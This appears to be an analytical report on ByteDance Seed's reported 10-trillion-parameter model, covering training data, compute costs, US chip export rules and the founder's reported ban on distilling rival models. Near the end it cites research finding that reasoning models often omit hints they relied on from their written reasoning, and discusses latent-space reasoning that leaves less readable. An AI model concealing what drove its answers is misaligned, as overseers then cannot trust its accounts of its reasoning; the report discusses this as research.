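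Zhu's figure of 200 trillion tokens describes competitors that do not publish such numbers, and it comes from a speech that argued for spending more on data. Zhu did not say whether the total includes repeated tokens. The figure suggests what Seed's managers think they have to match, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

If the figure is roughly right, ByteDance would need far more than the 12 trillion tokens it used for Seed-OSS. Its more recent closed models may well have used more, but the company has not said how many.

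More data alone would not close the gap in ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but that testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI's training methods lagged behind other labs'.

### What synthetic data costs

Zhu's numbers imply that a lab keeps one generated token in ten. It has to pay for all ten. Writing a token takes only the forward part of the calculation, two operations per active parameter, so the cost of 1,000 trillion tokens depends on the size of the model that writes them. For a model as large as K2, it is

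2 × 32 billion × 1,000 trillion = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a third of the computation needed to pre-train the 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts. Generating the text with a model that has K3's 104 billion active parameters would take 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the pre-training itself. Chips also run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it, because a model has to generate each passage one token at a time. So a company that is short of chips cannot easily use synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text.

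ByteDance has experience processing tokens at this volume, though its total traffic overstates how much text its models generate. In June its Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day, a rate that would reach 1,000 trillion in five or six days. But people close to Volcano Engine told 晚点LatePost that more than half of those tokens went through the video and image models Seedance and Seedream. If so, the language models would take at least 11 days to process 1,000 trillion tokens. Much of their traffic is also text that customers send in, and reading text takes less compute than writing it. The chips that handle this traffic are also busy serving those customers.

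### Is there enough text?

AI商业评论 questioned where ByteDance would find enough data to train a model with 10 trillion parameters. It cited the Chinchilla result, that training data should double whenever the number of parameters doubles, and an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text written by people. At current rates of use, developers could exhaust that stock between 2026 and 2032.

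At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, or two thirds of the stock of text. AI商业评论 did not do this calculation. There would be enough text even if the ratio applied to every parameter of a sparse model. Training on 100 trillion tokens would use a third of the stock.

The estimate is very uncertain, however. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Epoch AI's researchers, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If the lowest figure is right, a 100-trillion-token training run would use all of the text, and no company can collect all the public text in the world. The objection therefore has some force, though more because ByteDance may struggle to gather and clean enough good text than because too little exists.

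AI商业评论 reported that ByteDance had turned its data team into a top-level department, AI Data and Security, and that the department's former head was rumoured to have left. The team's promotion suggests that managers see data as a bottleneck. The rumoured departure is weak evidence about the supply of text, especially since Seed reorganised its data teams again a few days later.

#### Using the same text again

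The easiest way to make up for a shortage of good text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how well this works in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value fell until further passes eventually added nothing. According to their fitted curve, four passes over a collection of text are worth about as much as one pass over a collection 3.7 times as large.

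ByteDance could therefore train on 100 trillion tokens by going through 25 trillion good ones four times, and lose only about 7% of the benefit of using 100 trillion different tokens. Those 25 trillion would be roughly twice the data it used for Seed-OSS, and much easier to collect than 100 trillion. But Muennighoff and colleagues tested dense models of up to about 9 billion parameters. A far larger model can memorise text sooner, so the useful number of passes may be lower.

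Repetition does not enlarge Epoch AI's stock, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for it.

#### Having models write it

*BeyondWeb* presents a method for generating training text, motivated by the finding that simply adding more data brings diminishing returns. Models trained on its synthetic text learned faster and performed better than those trained on existing datasets. On its *LLM* page, ByteDance Seed's language team lists large-scale synthetic data among its research topics, as a way past the slow growth of natural text. ByteDance would presumably generate this text with its own models, since Zhang Yiming opposes copying from rivals.

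AI商业评论 cited research from Oxford and Meta on "model collapse", in which models that rely too heavily on synthetic data permanently lose rare information. The effect is strongest when each generation of models trains mainly on the previous one's output. A developer runs less risk if it keeps the human-written text, adds synthetic text to it and discards nine tenths of what the models write.

Synthetic data suits mathematics and programming well, because a model can reword a textbook, or work through thousands of new exercises and keep those with correct answers. But a model cannot supply the founding year of an obscure museum if that year was missing from its own training data. This is a difficulty for Seed's plan, because storing rare facts is the clearest advantage of a very large model, and for those ByteDance needs documents that people wrote.

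#### Images, video and purchased data

Video would add many tokens. Sampled at one frame a second, with 250 tokens per frame, an hour of video yields 900,000 tokens, so about 110 million hours would yield 100 trillion. ByteDance runs Douyin and TikTok, which give it access to more video than most of its competitors have, although it may not be allowed to train on all of it.

Video tokens are poor substitutes for text. An hour of street footage may teach a model how objects move, but very little law or algebra. Developers have usually added images late in training and in large amounts, often half of the data or more. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that, with the total number of image and text tokens fixed, mixing in a smaller share of images from early on gave better results. If that holds for video and for larger models, a developer will still need mostly text.

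Zhu also mentioned data that Seed had legally purchased and pipelines it had built to produce and filter its own data, but gave no amounts. Buying whole archives of books or journals can add a lot of data, but commissioned material is written too slowly to do so. An expert who writes 1,000 words an hour produces about 1,300 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take some 750 million hours. ByteDance would buy commissioned material for its quality, perhaps to use at the end of pre-training or in post-training.

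ByteDance seems able to collect 100 trillion training tokens from these sources combined. It is harder to tell whether the tokens would be good enough, and Seed's trial runs could provide better evidence of that than any outside estimate.

### Getting more from each chip

Zhu told the audience that a company without ample resources can reach the limit of what AI can do only if it uses computation much more efficiently than others. Seed has published research on two ways to do this, and Zhu said it was working on a third.

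MegaScale, the training system ByteDance built in 2023, increases the share of a chip's capacity that goes into useful work. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for results from other chips, so MegaScale's engineers arranged the work to let a chip calculate while data is still travelling. According to 王's transcript, the useful share was over 55%, at least 1.3 times what the main open-source systems achieved at the time. If ByteDance managed 55% on H100s instead of the 40% assumed above, the 174-day run would take about 126 days.

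It may not achieve that with a mixture of experts. The experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send each token to the right ones and collect the results, which adds to the waiting. ByteDance built MegaScale-MoE to reduce this delay. Zhu said it had made training significantly more efficient but gave no percentage.

Hyper-Connections, which Seed proposed in late 2024, changes the model instead. An ordinary language model carries information from layer to layer in one stream, and each layer adds its results to it. After a hundred layers, the early results are hard to recover. Seed split the stream into several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. This made a mixture-of-experts model train 1.8 times as fast, reaching the same loss with about 56% of the tokens.

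A gain of that size would shorten the 174-day run by two and a half months. But the model in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of 10 trillion, and such gains often shrink as models grow.

The third method, low-precision training, stores and multiplies numbers with fewer digits. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the numbers take up half the memory. But the rounding errors are larger, and over millions of steps they can make the loss jump or stop falling. Engineers therefore keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision, which reduces the gain. Zhu said that Seed had improved its low-precision training in 2026 but did not say by how much.

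Seed's published methods also help its competitors. DeepSeek developed Hyper-Connections further and, according to Zhu, used its own version in V4. Moonshot addressed the same bottleneck in K3 with a different design that lets a layer directly use the outputs of much earlier layers. To gain on these companies through efficiency, ByteDance would need improvements it has not published.

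## The chips and money available to ByteDance

ByteDance can almost certainly afford to train a model with 10 trillion parameters. The 30,000 chips assumed above would cost $600 million at $20,000 each, the price the Financial Times reported for Nvidia's H200. Servers, networking and buildings would add to that, but ByteDance reportedly spends more than $20 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Obtaining the chips is harder, because the United States limits which ones Chinese companies can buy and, since November 2026, how many they can rent in other countries.

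### What ByteDance plans to spend

In December 2025, two unnamed people told the Financial Times that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending in 2026, up from 150 billion in 2025. The plan included 85 billion yuan for AI processors (Zhang and Xing, 2025, *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*).

Two higher figures followed in May. On 9 May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) put the plan at more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase partly to rising memory-chip prices, so some of the extra money would buy no extra computing power. On 27 May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing up to $70 billion. Budgets rarely more than double in 18 days, so the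 higher figure may have been a proposal that managers were weighing against the existing plan.

Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026) gave Bloomberg's full range as 400 billion to 500 billion yuan ($59 billion to $74 billion), with $100 billion possible in 2027. It reported that ByteDance had "committed" to the increase, a stronger word than Bloomberg's "discussing". In December 邓 and 张 still cited Bloomberg for both amounts and described them as under consideration. Asia Tech Review put ByteDance's 2025 spending at about $25 billion, so $100 billion would be about four times as much.

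That 2027 figure predates the latest American export rule. On 2 December, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cited three sources who expected AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. The story gave no new total for ByteDance.

Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance would pay for much of the 2026 spending from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that net profit for the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage, although revenue rose by around 30%. 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款* (2026) reported in September that ByteDance had also secured a $29.6 billion loan for general corporate purposes, though the banks had yet to sign it. Dina's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest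 loan this year* (2026) reported that the company had sought $20 billion and raised the amount after banks offered more than $30 billion.

The large American companies spend far more. 鞭牛士Bianews put the combined 2026 spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $725 billion, an average of $181 billion each. ByteDance would spend about two fifths of that average if its spending is $70 billion, and about a sixth if it is Feng's figure of $30 billion. The American companies can also buy Nvidia's best chips.

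### Buying Nvidia chips

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, relaxed its licensing policy for some less advanced chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips, but it now considers each application separately.

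Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller can ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent anyone barred from using the chips from accessing them remotely.

The most important chip under this policy is the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. ByteDance planned a trial order of 20,000, according to Zhang and Xing. The mixture-of-experts run would take about 260 days on 20,000 chips, compared with 174 days on 30,000.

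Chinese companies also need their own government's permission to import the H200. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) reported that Nvidia hoped to ship the first batch by February 2026. In May, however, Feng wrote that Beijing had not approved imports, although Washington had approved exports. Unless Beijing has since approved them, ByteDance cannot legally import H200s into mainland China, even with an American licence.

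The American controls still apply if ByteDance buys the chips through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated this requirement in guidance on 31 May.

### Renting computing power abroad

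Until November 2026, ByteDance could rent chips it could not buy. For example, a data-centre company in Malaysia would install the chips, and engineers in China would use them over the internet. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models this way in Southeast Asia, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

Zhang and Xing wrote that ByteDance was spending billions of dollars on foreign leases. Companies usually record such leases as operating expenses, so the capital-spending figures understate how much computing power ByteDance pays for.

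DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, received 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, according to a Reuters report cited by 황. Reuters presumed that this customer was ByteDance. In October DayOne secured about $3.67 billion in further financing to expand its site in Johor, Malaysia. These figures give some idea of the scale of ByteDance's renting, but they do not show how many chips it rents there or whether it uses them for training.

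The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this kind of rental from 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give companies with Chinese parents a significant amount of computing power. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer's parent company is American.

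Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12,000,000. This official measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the calculation is roughly

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 per chip

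12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The 174-day run would take about 19 years on 750 chips. ByteDance could not avoid the limit by renting 750 chips at each of 40 linked sites, because the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The bureau says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they could lose access to new chips. If ByteDance had started a six-month training run abroad on 7 August, the run would finish shortly before that deadline. A run that began in October or later could still be under way then, and the data centre might need a licence for ByteDance to finish it.

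The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips to run TikTok's recommendations. Using the same chips to train a language model would probably require a licence, because Morrison Foerster reads the rule as also covering later changes in how a data centre's chips are used.

On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt in shipments.

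### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance has designed chips since 2020 and has more than 1,000 people working on them, including over 500 on AI chips, according to 鲍 in *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产*. Its AI chip, SeedChip, is for inference (running finished models). 鲍 reported in June that ByteDance planned to make at least 100,000 SeedChips in 2026 and might later raise that to 350,000.

Those 100,000 SeedChips could handle some of Doubao's daily traffic and free Nvidia chips for training. They would not add directly to a training run, because training needs more memory for intermediate results and very fast connections between chips, and inference chips often lack one or both.

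ByteDance is also developing a CPU, the general-purpose processor that manages a server's work. Chen (2026) reported in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that the American chipmaker Qualcomm was helping ByteDance secure manufacturing capacity. According to 鲍, mass production is planned for the second half of 2027. That is probably too late for the training run reported in August, and a CPU does very little of the arithmetic in training.

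All these plans predate the November rule, which makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. AsiaOne reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had suspended some of their advanced orders and was steering designers towards much older manufacturing processes. If ByteDance relies on TSMC or its Korean competitor Samsung for SeedChip, it may struggle to reach 350,000.

### Domestic chips and Seed-OSS

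In response to the rule, ByteDance is moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to its own chips and those of Huawei and Cambricon, its long-standing Chinese suppliers. AsiaOne's sources said the company had not decided how much to move. Smaller suppliers may benefit too, and analysts quoted in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) thought Iluvatar CoreX had the best chance among them.

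These suppliers cannot make enough chips to meet demand. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has had trouble expanding its output. Substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server, are also scarce. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030. That is more than the 85 billion yuan it originally planned to spend on all its AI processors in 2026.

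Chinese chips are also slower. 第一财经 reported that DeepSeek had reached 425 trillion operations a second in one step of running a model on Huawei's Ascend 950, about 98.5% of the chip's maximum. That puts the maximum at about 430 trillion, less than half the H100's if both figures are for 16-bit numbers. ByteDance would need about 70,000 such chips to match 30,000 H100s, even if it used them equally efficiently. In November the state-owned operator China Mobile invited bids for 52,160 AI chips, so there are orders approaching that size in China, though a tender doesn't guarantee delivery.

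In the December speech, Zhu Wenjia said that Seed had pre-trained Seed-OSS, its 2025 open-weight model, on Chinese chips and would later train larger models on them. Yicai Global reported that ByteDance expected to use the next generation of those chips for the larger runs.

Seed-OSS has 36 billion parameters. A model with 10 trillion would have about 280 times as many, and one with LatePost's minimum of 5 trillion about 140 times. The difference in computation is smaller because Seed-OSS is a dense model. Its pre-training on 12 trillion tokens took about

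6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts would take about 70 times as much.

Seed could have trained Seed-OSS on a fairly small cluster. Even at a tenth of the useful speed assumed for an H100, 10,000 chips would have finished in about 75 days. The project shows that ByteDance can pre-train a model from start to finish on Chinese hardware, but it is weak evidence that the company can keep 70,000 of those chips working together. A mixture-of-experts model would be even harder to train across that many chips. In 邓 and 张's summary, Zhu did not say which domestic chips Seed used, how many it used or how long the training took.

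The brokerage Citic Securities, which 第一财经 also cited, predicted that Chinese chips would be able to meet more of the training needs of large models in 2027. It acknowledged that they still performed worse than advanced foreign hardware.

### Where ByteDance might be training the model

LatePost, the published summaries of the Financial Times article and the accounts of Zhu's speech do not specify where ByteDance is training its large model or which chips it is using. Rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia are the most likely choice for a run that began in the summer of 2026. ByteDance had reportedly trained models there before, the November rule did not yet exist, and H200s were apparently still unavailable in mainland China.

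ByteDance could instead have used Nvidia chips it already owned, since it was training on more than 10,000 GPUs by 2023. Domestic chips seem less likely, because Zhu spoke of training larger models on them as something for the future. They might become more likely if the main run had not started by December and the company could not get licences for its foreign sites.

### How much the chip limits affect ByteDance

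Executives at Chinese AI companies say they are short of computing power. Zhu said Seed's resources were not ample, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Both had reasons to stress the shortage, since Zhu was arguing for more efficient training and Lau was speaking as Tencent prepared to spend less. Delays at other companies are stronger evidence. AsiaOne reported that the start-up Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot had warned its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months.

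ByteDance has more ways to cope with a chip shortage than most Chinese companies. Its original 2026 budget included 85 billion yuan for AI processors, while Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027. These figures cover different years and different kinds of chips. ByteDance also has its own inference chips, and one of its investors told the Financial Times that being unlisted made it easier to invest aggressively for the long term. But its foreign sites are no longer a clear advantage. If ByteDance is DayOne's main customer, it may have more to lose from the November rule than a company that rents little abroad.

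ByteDance can probably carry out one very large training run despite the chip limits, but the same chips also have to cover trial runs, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and Doubao's users. This is consistent with LatePost's report that ByteDance could no longer easily support several lines of development. An American developer with chips to spare could train two versions of a large model, or start again if the first went wrong, while ByteDance may have to choose one design and wait months for another attempt if it fails.

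## The reported instruction to build without distilling rival models

A company short of chips can improve its language models with fairly little computing power by distillation, training them on the outputs of a stronger model. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told Seed's staff in July 2026 that the company would not distill rivals' models, even if its own fell behind for a while. Zhu Wenjia, the Seed manager, publicly defended the policy in December, so there is better evidence for it than for the 10-trillion-parameter figure.

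### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. How much the student can learn depends partly on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see.

The most informative output is the full set of probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. Suppose a text begins "She has a pet" and the teacher gives "dog" 0.5, "cat" 0.4 and "rabbit" 0.1. An ordinary training document contains only one of these words, but here the student can learn from all three at once. The training software adjusts the student to reduce

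loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

where each p is the teacher's probability for a word and each q is the student's. If the student gives the three words 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is about 1.26. It reaches its minimum of about 0.94 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used a larger model's probabilities to train a small model to recognise handwritten digits, and left every 3 out of the small model's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, the small model recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned from the larger model's probabilities which 2s and 8s looked a little like a 3.

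A developer can get full probabilities from its own models and from open-weight ones. Services for closed models usually return only text, so a developer distils one by sending it questions, collecting the answers and fine-tuning the student on them.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model trained on those steps can learn methods that the answer alone doesn't reveal, such as checking a calculation or trying another approach. The makers of closed models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, partly to prevent copying.

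In self-distillation the developer's own model is the teacher, as Behemoth was for Meta's Maverick.

The argument inside ByteDance has been about using answers and written reasoning from other companies' models. Using a rival's published research is not distillation. When DeepSeek developed Seed's Hyper-Connections further, it used an idea from a paper and needed no output from a ByteDance model. A developer can also avoid the cost of pre-training by downloading an open-weight model and continuing to train it. This is not distillation either, because the developer starts from the model's own parameters.

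Distillation is tempting because it is an inexpensive way to produce good training text. Generating a trillion tokens with a model like Kimi K3 takes roughly a thousandth of the computation needed to pre-train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. A trillion tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $40 million at its standard price, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to train competing models.

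### What Zhang and Zhu said

The Information published the first report, *ByteDance's Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*, in early August. Its account of the July meeting came from two ByteDance employees, according to DoNews. Other managers had been explaining why the company would not use distillation to get ahead when Zhang, who had seldom spoken at Seed's meetings, joined in. Zhang said ByteDance should be willing to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but did not specify them.

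Drawing on LatePost's own information about the meeting, 陈 and 高 reported that Zhang argued distillation improves a model in the short term but only copies what Anthropic's Claude can already do. Zhang wanted Seed to build its advantages at a more basic level and to make models with a character of their own. However, 陈 and 高 relied on The Information for the remark about falling behind Chinese competitors.

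Zhu confirmed the decision on the record in the December speech. In the text 王 reproduced, Zhu said distillation would be the easiest choice for a company that wanted to release a strong model within a few months, but that Seed had discussed it and decided against it because of the long-term problems it would cause. The text does not confirm the wording of Zhang's remarks in July.

Outlets differed on the scope of the decision. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) presented it as a ban, while TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) noted that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

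The most detailed account of the rule is by the technology journalist Luo Yihang, whose Chinese-language report for Guixinren appeared a day after The Information's. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarised it in English. According to Luo's anonymous sources, Seed's researchers may distil ByteDance's own models but not competitors' models, whether closed or open-weight. By this account, both descriptions are partly right, because the ban covers rivals' models but not self-distillation.

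### A rule from 2023 and three attempts to change it

ByteDance has distilled a rival's model before. Fortune (2024) recounted that The Verge reported in December 2023 that ByteDance was using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot, in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance said at the time that it had used text generated by OpenAI's GPT early in the project and had removed it from its training data around mid-2023.

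Luo dates the rule slightly earlier. Luo says ByteDance introduced checks on the use of OpenAI's service in April 2023, and the model team then told staff to keep GPT's text out of the training data. A later review sampled outputs from ByteDance's models and measured how closely they resembled GPT's. Managers wanted to know, among other things, whether the people hired to write training examples had privately used GPT to do the work.

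The two accounts are compatible, because a company can need some months to remove material that a new rule forbids. But ByteDance evidently introduced the rule after its engineers had begun to distil. Leiphone quoted an unnamed executive at another large Chinese company as saying that ByteDance also distilled at first, and that Zhang later chose the slower route of building without it.

Seed's researchers asked for an exception at least three times from 2025, according to Pekingnology:

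- After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, some of them proposed adding answers from leading American models to Seed's training data.
- Around the end of 2025, American labs began to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in large numbers. ByteDance could not buy them and had trained its video model Seedance 2.0 largely on the much slower H20. More researchers now thought that Seed should distil if nothing else worked.
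- After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, researchers proposed generating large amounts of reasoning, code and examples of tool use. Some suggested a compromise in which Seed would distil only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without breaking a closed service's terms.

Zhang rejected the compromise too. Luo reported that after the July meeting, Seed adopted a more explicit policy that also covers open-weight models, including K3, and began using technical checks to trace suspected distillation.

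AI商业评论 wrote that Zhang had personally vetoed distillation all three times. According to Pekingnology's summary, Luo named Zhang only in the third case and attributed the second refusal to top management. All the detailed versions of the three debates seem to come from Luo, so they do not confirm one another. Employees who spoke to The Information said independently that the argument was old and flared up whenever a Chinese company released a strong open-weight model.

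#### Whether TikTok was a reason

The reports disagree about Zhang's motive. The Information, citing people close to the company, wrote that "one reason" was ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok. Training on American models could invite new scrutiny from Washington. Luo's sources said TikTok carried "almost zero" weight in the decision.

Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) gave TikTok a larger role than the original story did, writing that the reasoning "traces back to TikTok", which suggests a main cause. Sunil (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming says company won’t rely on AI distillation*, kept closer to the original and said TikTok partly influenced the decision.

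The rule's age supports Luo's version, because governments were not yet arguing over distillation in 2023, though ByteDance may now be keeping the rule for a different reason. Extending the ban to K3 could also have a political motive, even though K3 is Chinese and free to download. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. If the accusation was true, a ByteDance model trained on K3's outputs would be learning indirectly from Claude, and the US government might object to that as well.

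Zhu's published reasons are all technical, but a manager who feared American regulators would also have given technical reasons, because admitting that fear at an award ceremony for students would have been awkward.

### Whether the instruction is connected to the 10-trillion-parameter model

The Next Web reported that a "pointed instruction" from Zhang was behind the 10-trillion-parameter model. Leiphone and AI商业评论 both presented the model as the alternative ByteDance chose after rejecting distillation.

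The original reports don't say that ByteDance is building the large model because it refuses to distil. 凤凰网科技's summary of the Financial Times article does not mention distillation. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific credited the Financial Times for its information about Seed and a separate Reuters report for Zhang's instruction. 陈 and 高 covered both subjects in one article, but they attributed the large model to Seed's poor half-year. Outlets appear to have connected the two stories largely because both leaked in the same week.

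Zhu's speech comes closest to an official link between avoiding distillation and building a larger model. Zhu presented training Seed's own models and increasing their scale as two parts of its attempt to reach the limit of what AI can do. Zhu also said that the experience Seed gained in building and selecting data for larger models would become a foundation for its independent work, but did not say that Seed was building a larger model because it would not distil.

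ByteDance could have pre-trained the same large model and then distilled Claude to finish it. The researchers who wanted to distil proposed adding the material to Seed's own training process, not replacing pre-training with it. Zhu's example of distillation was a few trillion tokens in post-training, compared with the roughly 100 trillion that a 10-trillion-parameter model might use in pre-training. The rule presumably applies to the model, since Seed is building it, but it mostly affects post-training.

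The rule reportedly forbids training on the outputs of Chinese models such as K3 as well as Western ones, but nobody has reported that it forbids learning from their research. Describing ByteDance as building "without copying Western labs" would therefore also be misleading. In the speech, Zhu spoke of following a path that others had found, noting that the leading foreign labs had recognised by late 2024 that giving a model more computation while it answers makes it more capable.

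### Zhang's argument that a copier cannot overtake

According to LatePost, Zhang's main objection was that a company that distils a rival's model can keep getting closer to it but will find it very hard to surpass it.

DeepSeek's own experiments offer some support. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved only 47.0%. Distillation therefore worked much better for a small model, though it did not match R1. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which is close to Zhang's position.

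But the student in that experiment was far smaller than its teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello and colleagues trained image-recognition models of the same size as their teachers, and the students outperformed them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older and weaker GPT-2. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level. It had learned from its teacher what the task was and used its own knowledge to do it better, although training on correct answers would have improved it further.

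A student model can therefore surpass its teacher. If ByteDance pre-trained a model larger than Claude and trained it equally well, a few trillion tokens from Claude would not necessarily limit its ability. Seed could also continue training it with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check, where feedback comes from the results and the student no longer depends on the teacher.

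Zhang's argument is stronger as a claim about organisations. A lab that waits for a competitor's next release and distils it will always be some months behind, because the competitor's model has to exist first. Whether a lab that uses distillation ends up in that position depends on what else it does with the time it saves.

### Zhu's argument that distilled data hides the quality of pre-training

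Zhu said the more important of two reasons was that distilled data would make it hard for Seed to tell whether its pre-training had been good or bad. Adding several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training would quickly improve the finished model. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu added that a team that does not know how a rival constructed the data cannot learn the method behind it.

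Suppose Seed tries two ways of filtering its pre-training data. With ordinary post-training, the resulting models score 60 and 66 on a programming test, so the engineers know which filter to keep. After heavy distillation, both might score 80. Users would get a better model either way, but the engineers could no longer tell which filter was better, and the difference may still matter on tasks the distilled data does not cover.

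*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, found an effect of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style and had hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the copied data did not cover. The researchers found that a better base model would help far more than additional imitation data.

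Distilled data did make weak models look strong to people reading their answers, which supports Zhu, but ordinary tests exposed the weakness, which undercuts the argument. Seed could measure the base model's loss on text outside its training data, or test the model before any post-training. It could also post-train one copy with distilled data and another without, and use the copy without it only to judge the pre-training. A second copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model would be expensive, but most such comparisons happen on small trial models.

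Tests of a base model do not reliably predict how good the finished product will be. Reinforcement learning can bring out abilities that hardly show beforehand. Engineers learn to read the early signs by taking many models through the whole training process, and Zhu worries that Seed would lose this practice. A manager might also find it hard to keep funding the undistilled copy when the distilled one is ready to sell.

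### Zhu's argument that there will be less to copy

Zhu also expects distillation to become less valuable, because models may do more of their reasoning in "latent space", as internal numbers that they never turn into words. Any reasoning that a developer could still collect would be odd and hard to read.

Seed is working on such models itself. Besides the looped model Ouro, Zhu described a design from late 2025 called Recycler, which feeds a model's internal state for each token back into it. Converting that state into words loses some of the information, so the model can reason with less loss this way than by writing down every step. If Seed and other labs succeed with these designs, outsiders will learn less from the text the models write.

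Even the reasoning that models write today is incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on questions that came with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Yet models trained on R1's incomplete reasoning still learned a great deal from it.

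Final answers will also remain visible. A model that repairs a program has to produce the repaired program, and one that operates other software has to send it readable commands. Another developer can record these outputs and train on them even without access to the model's reasoning.

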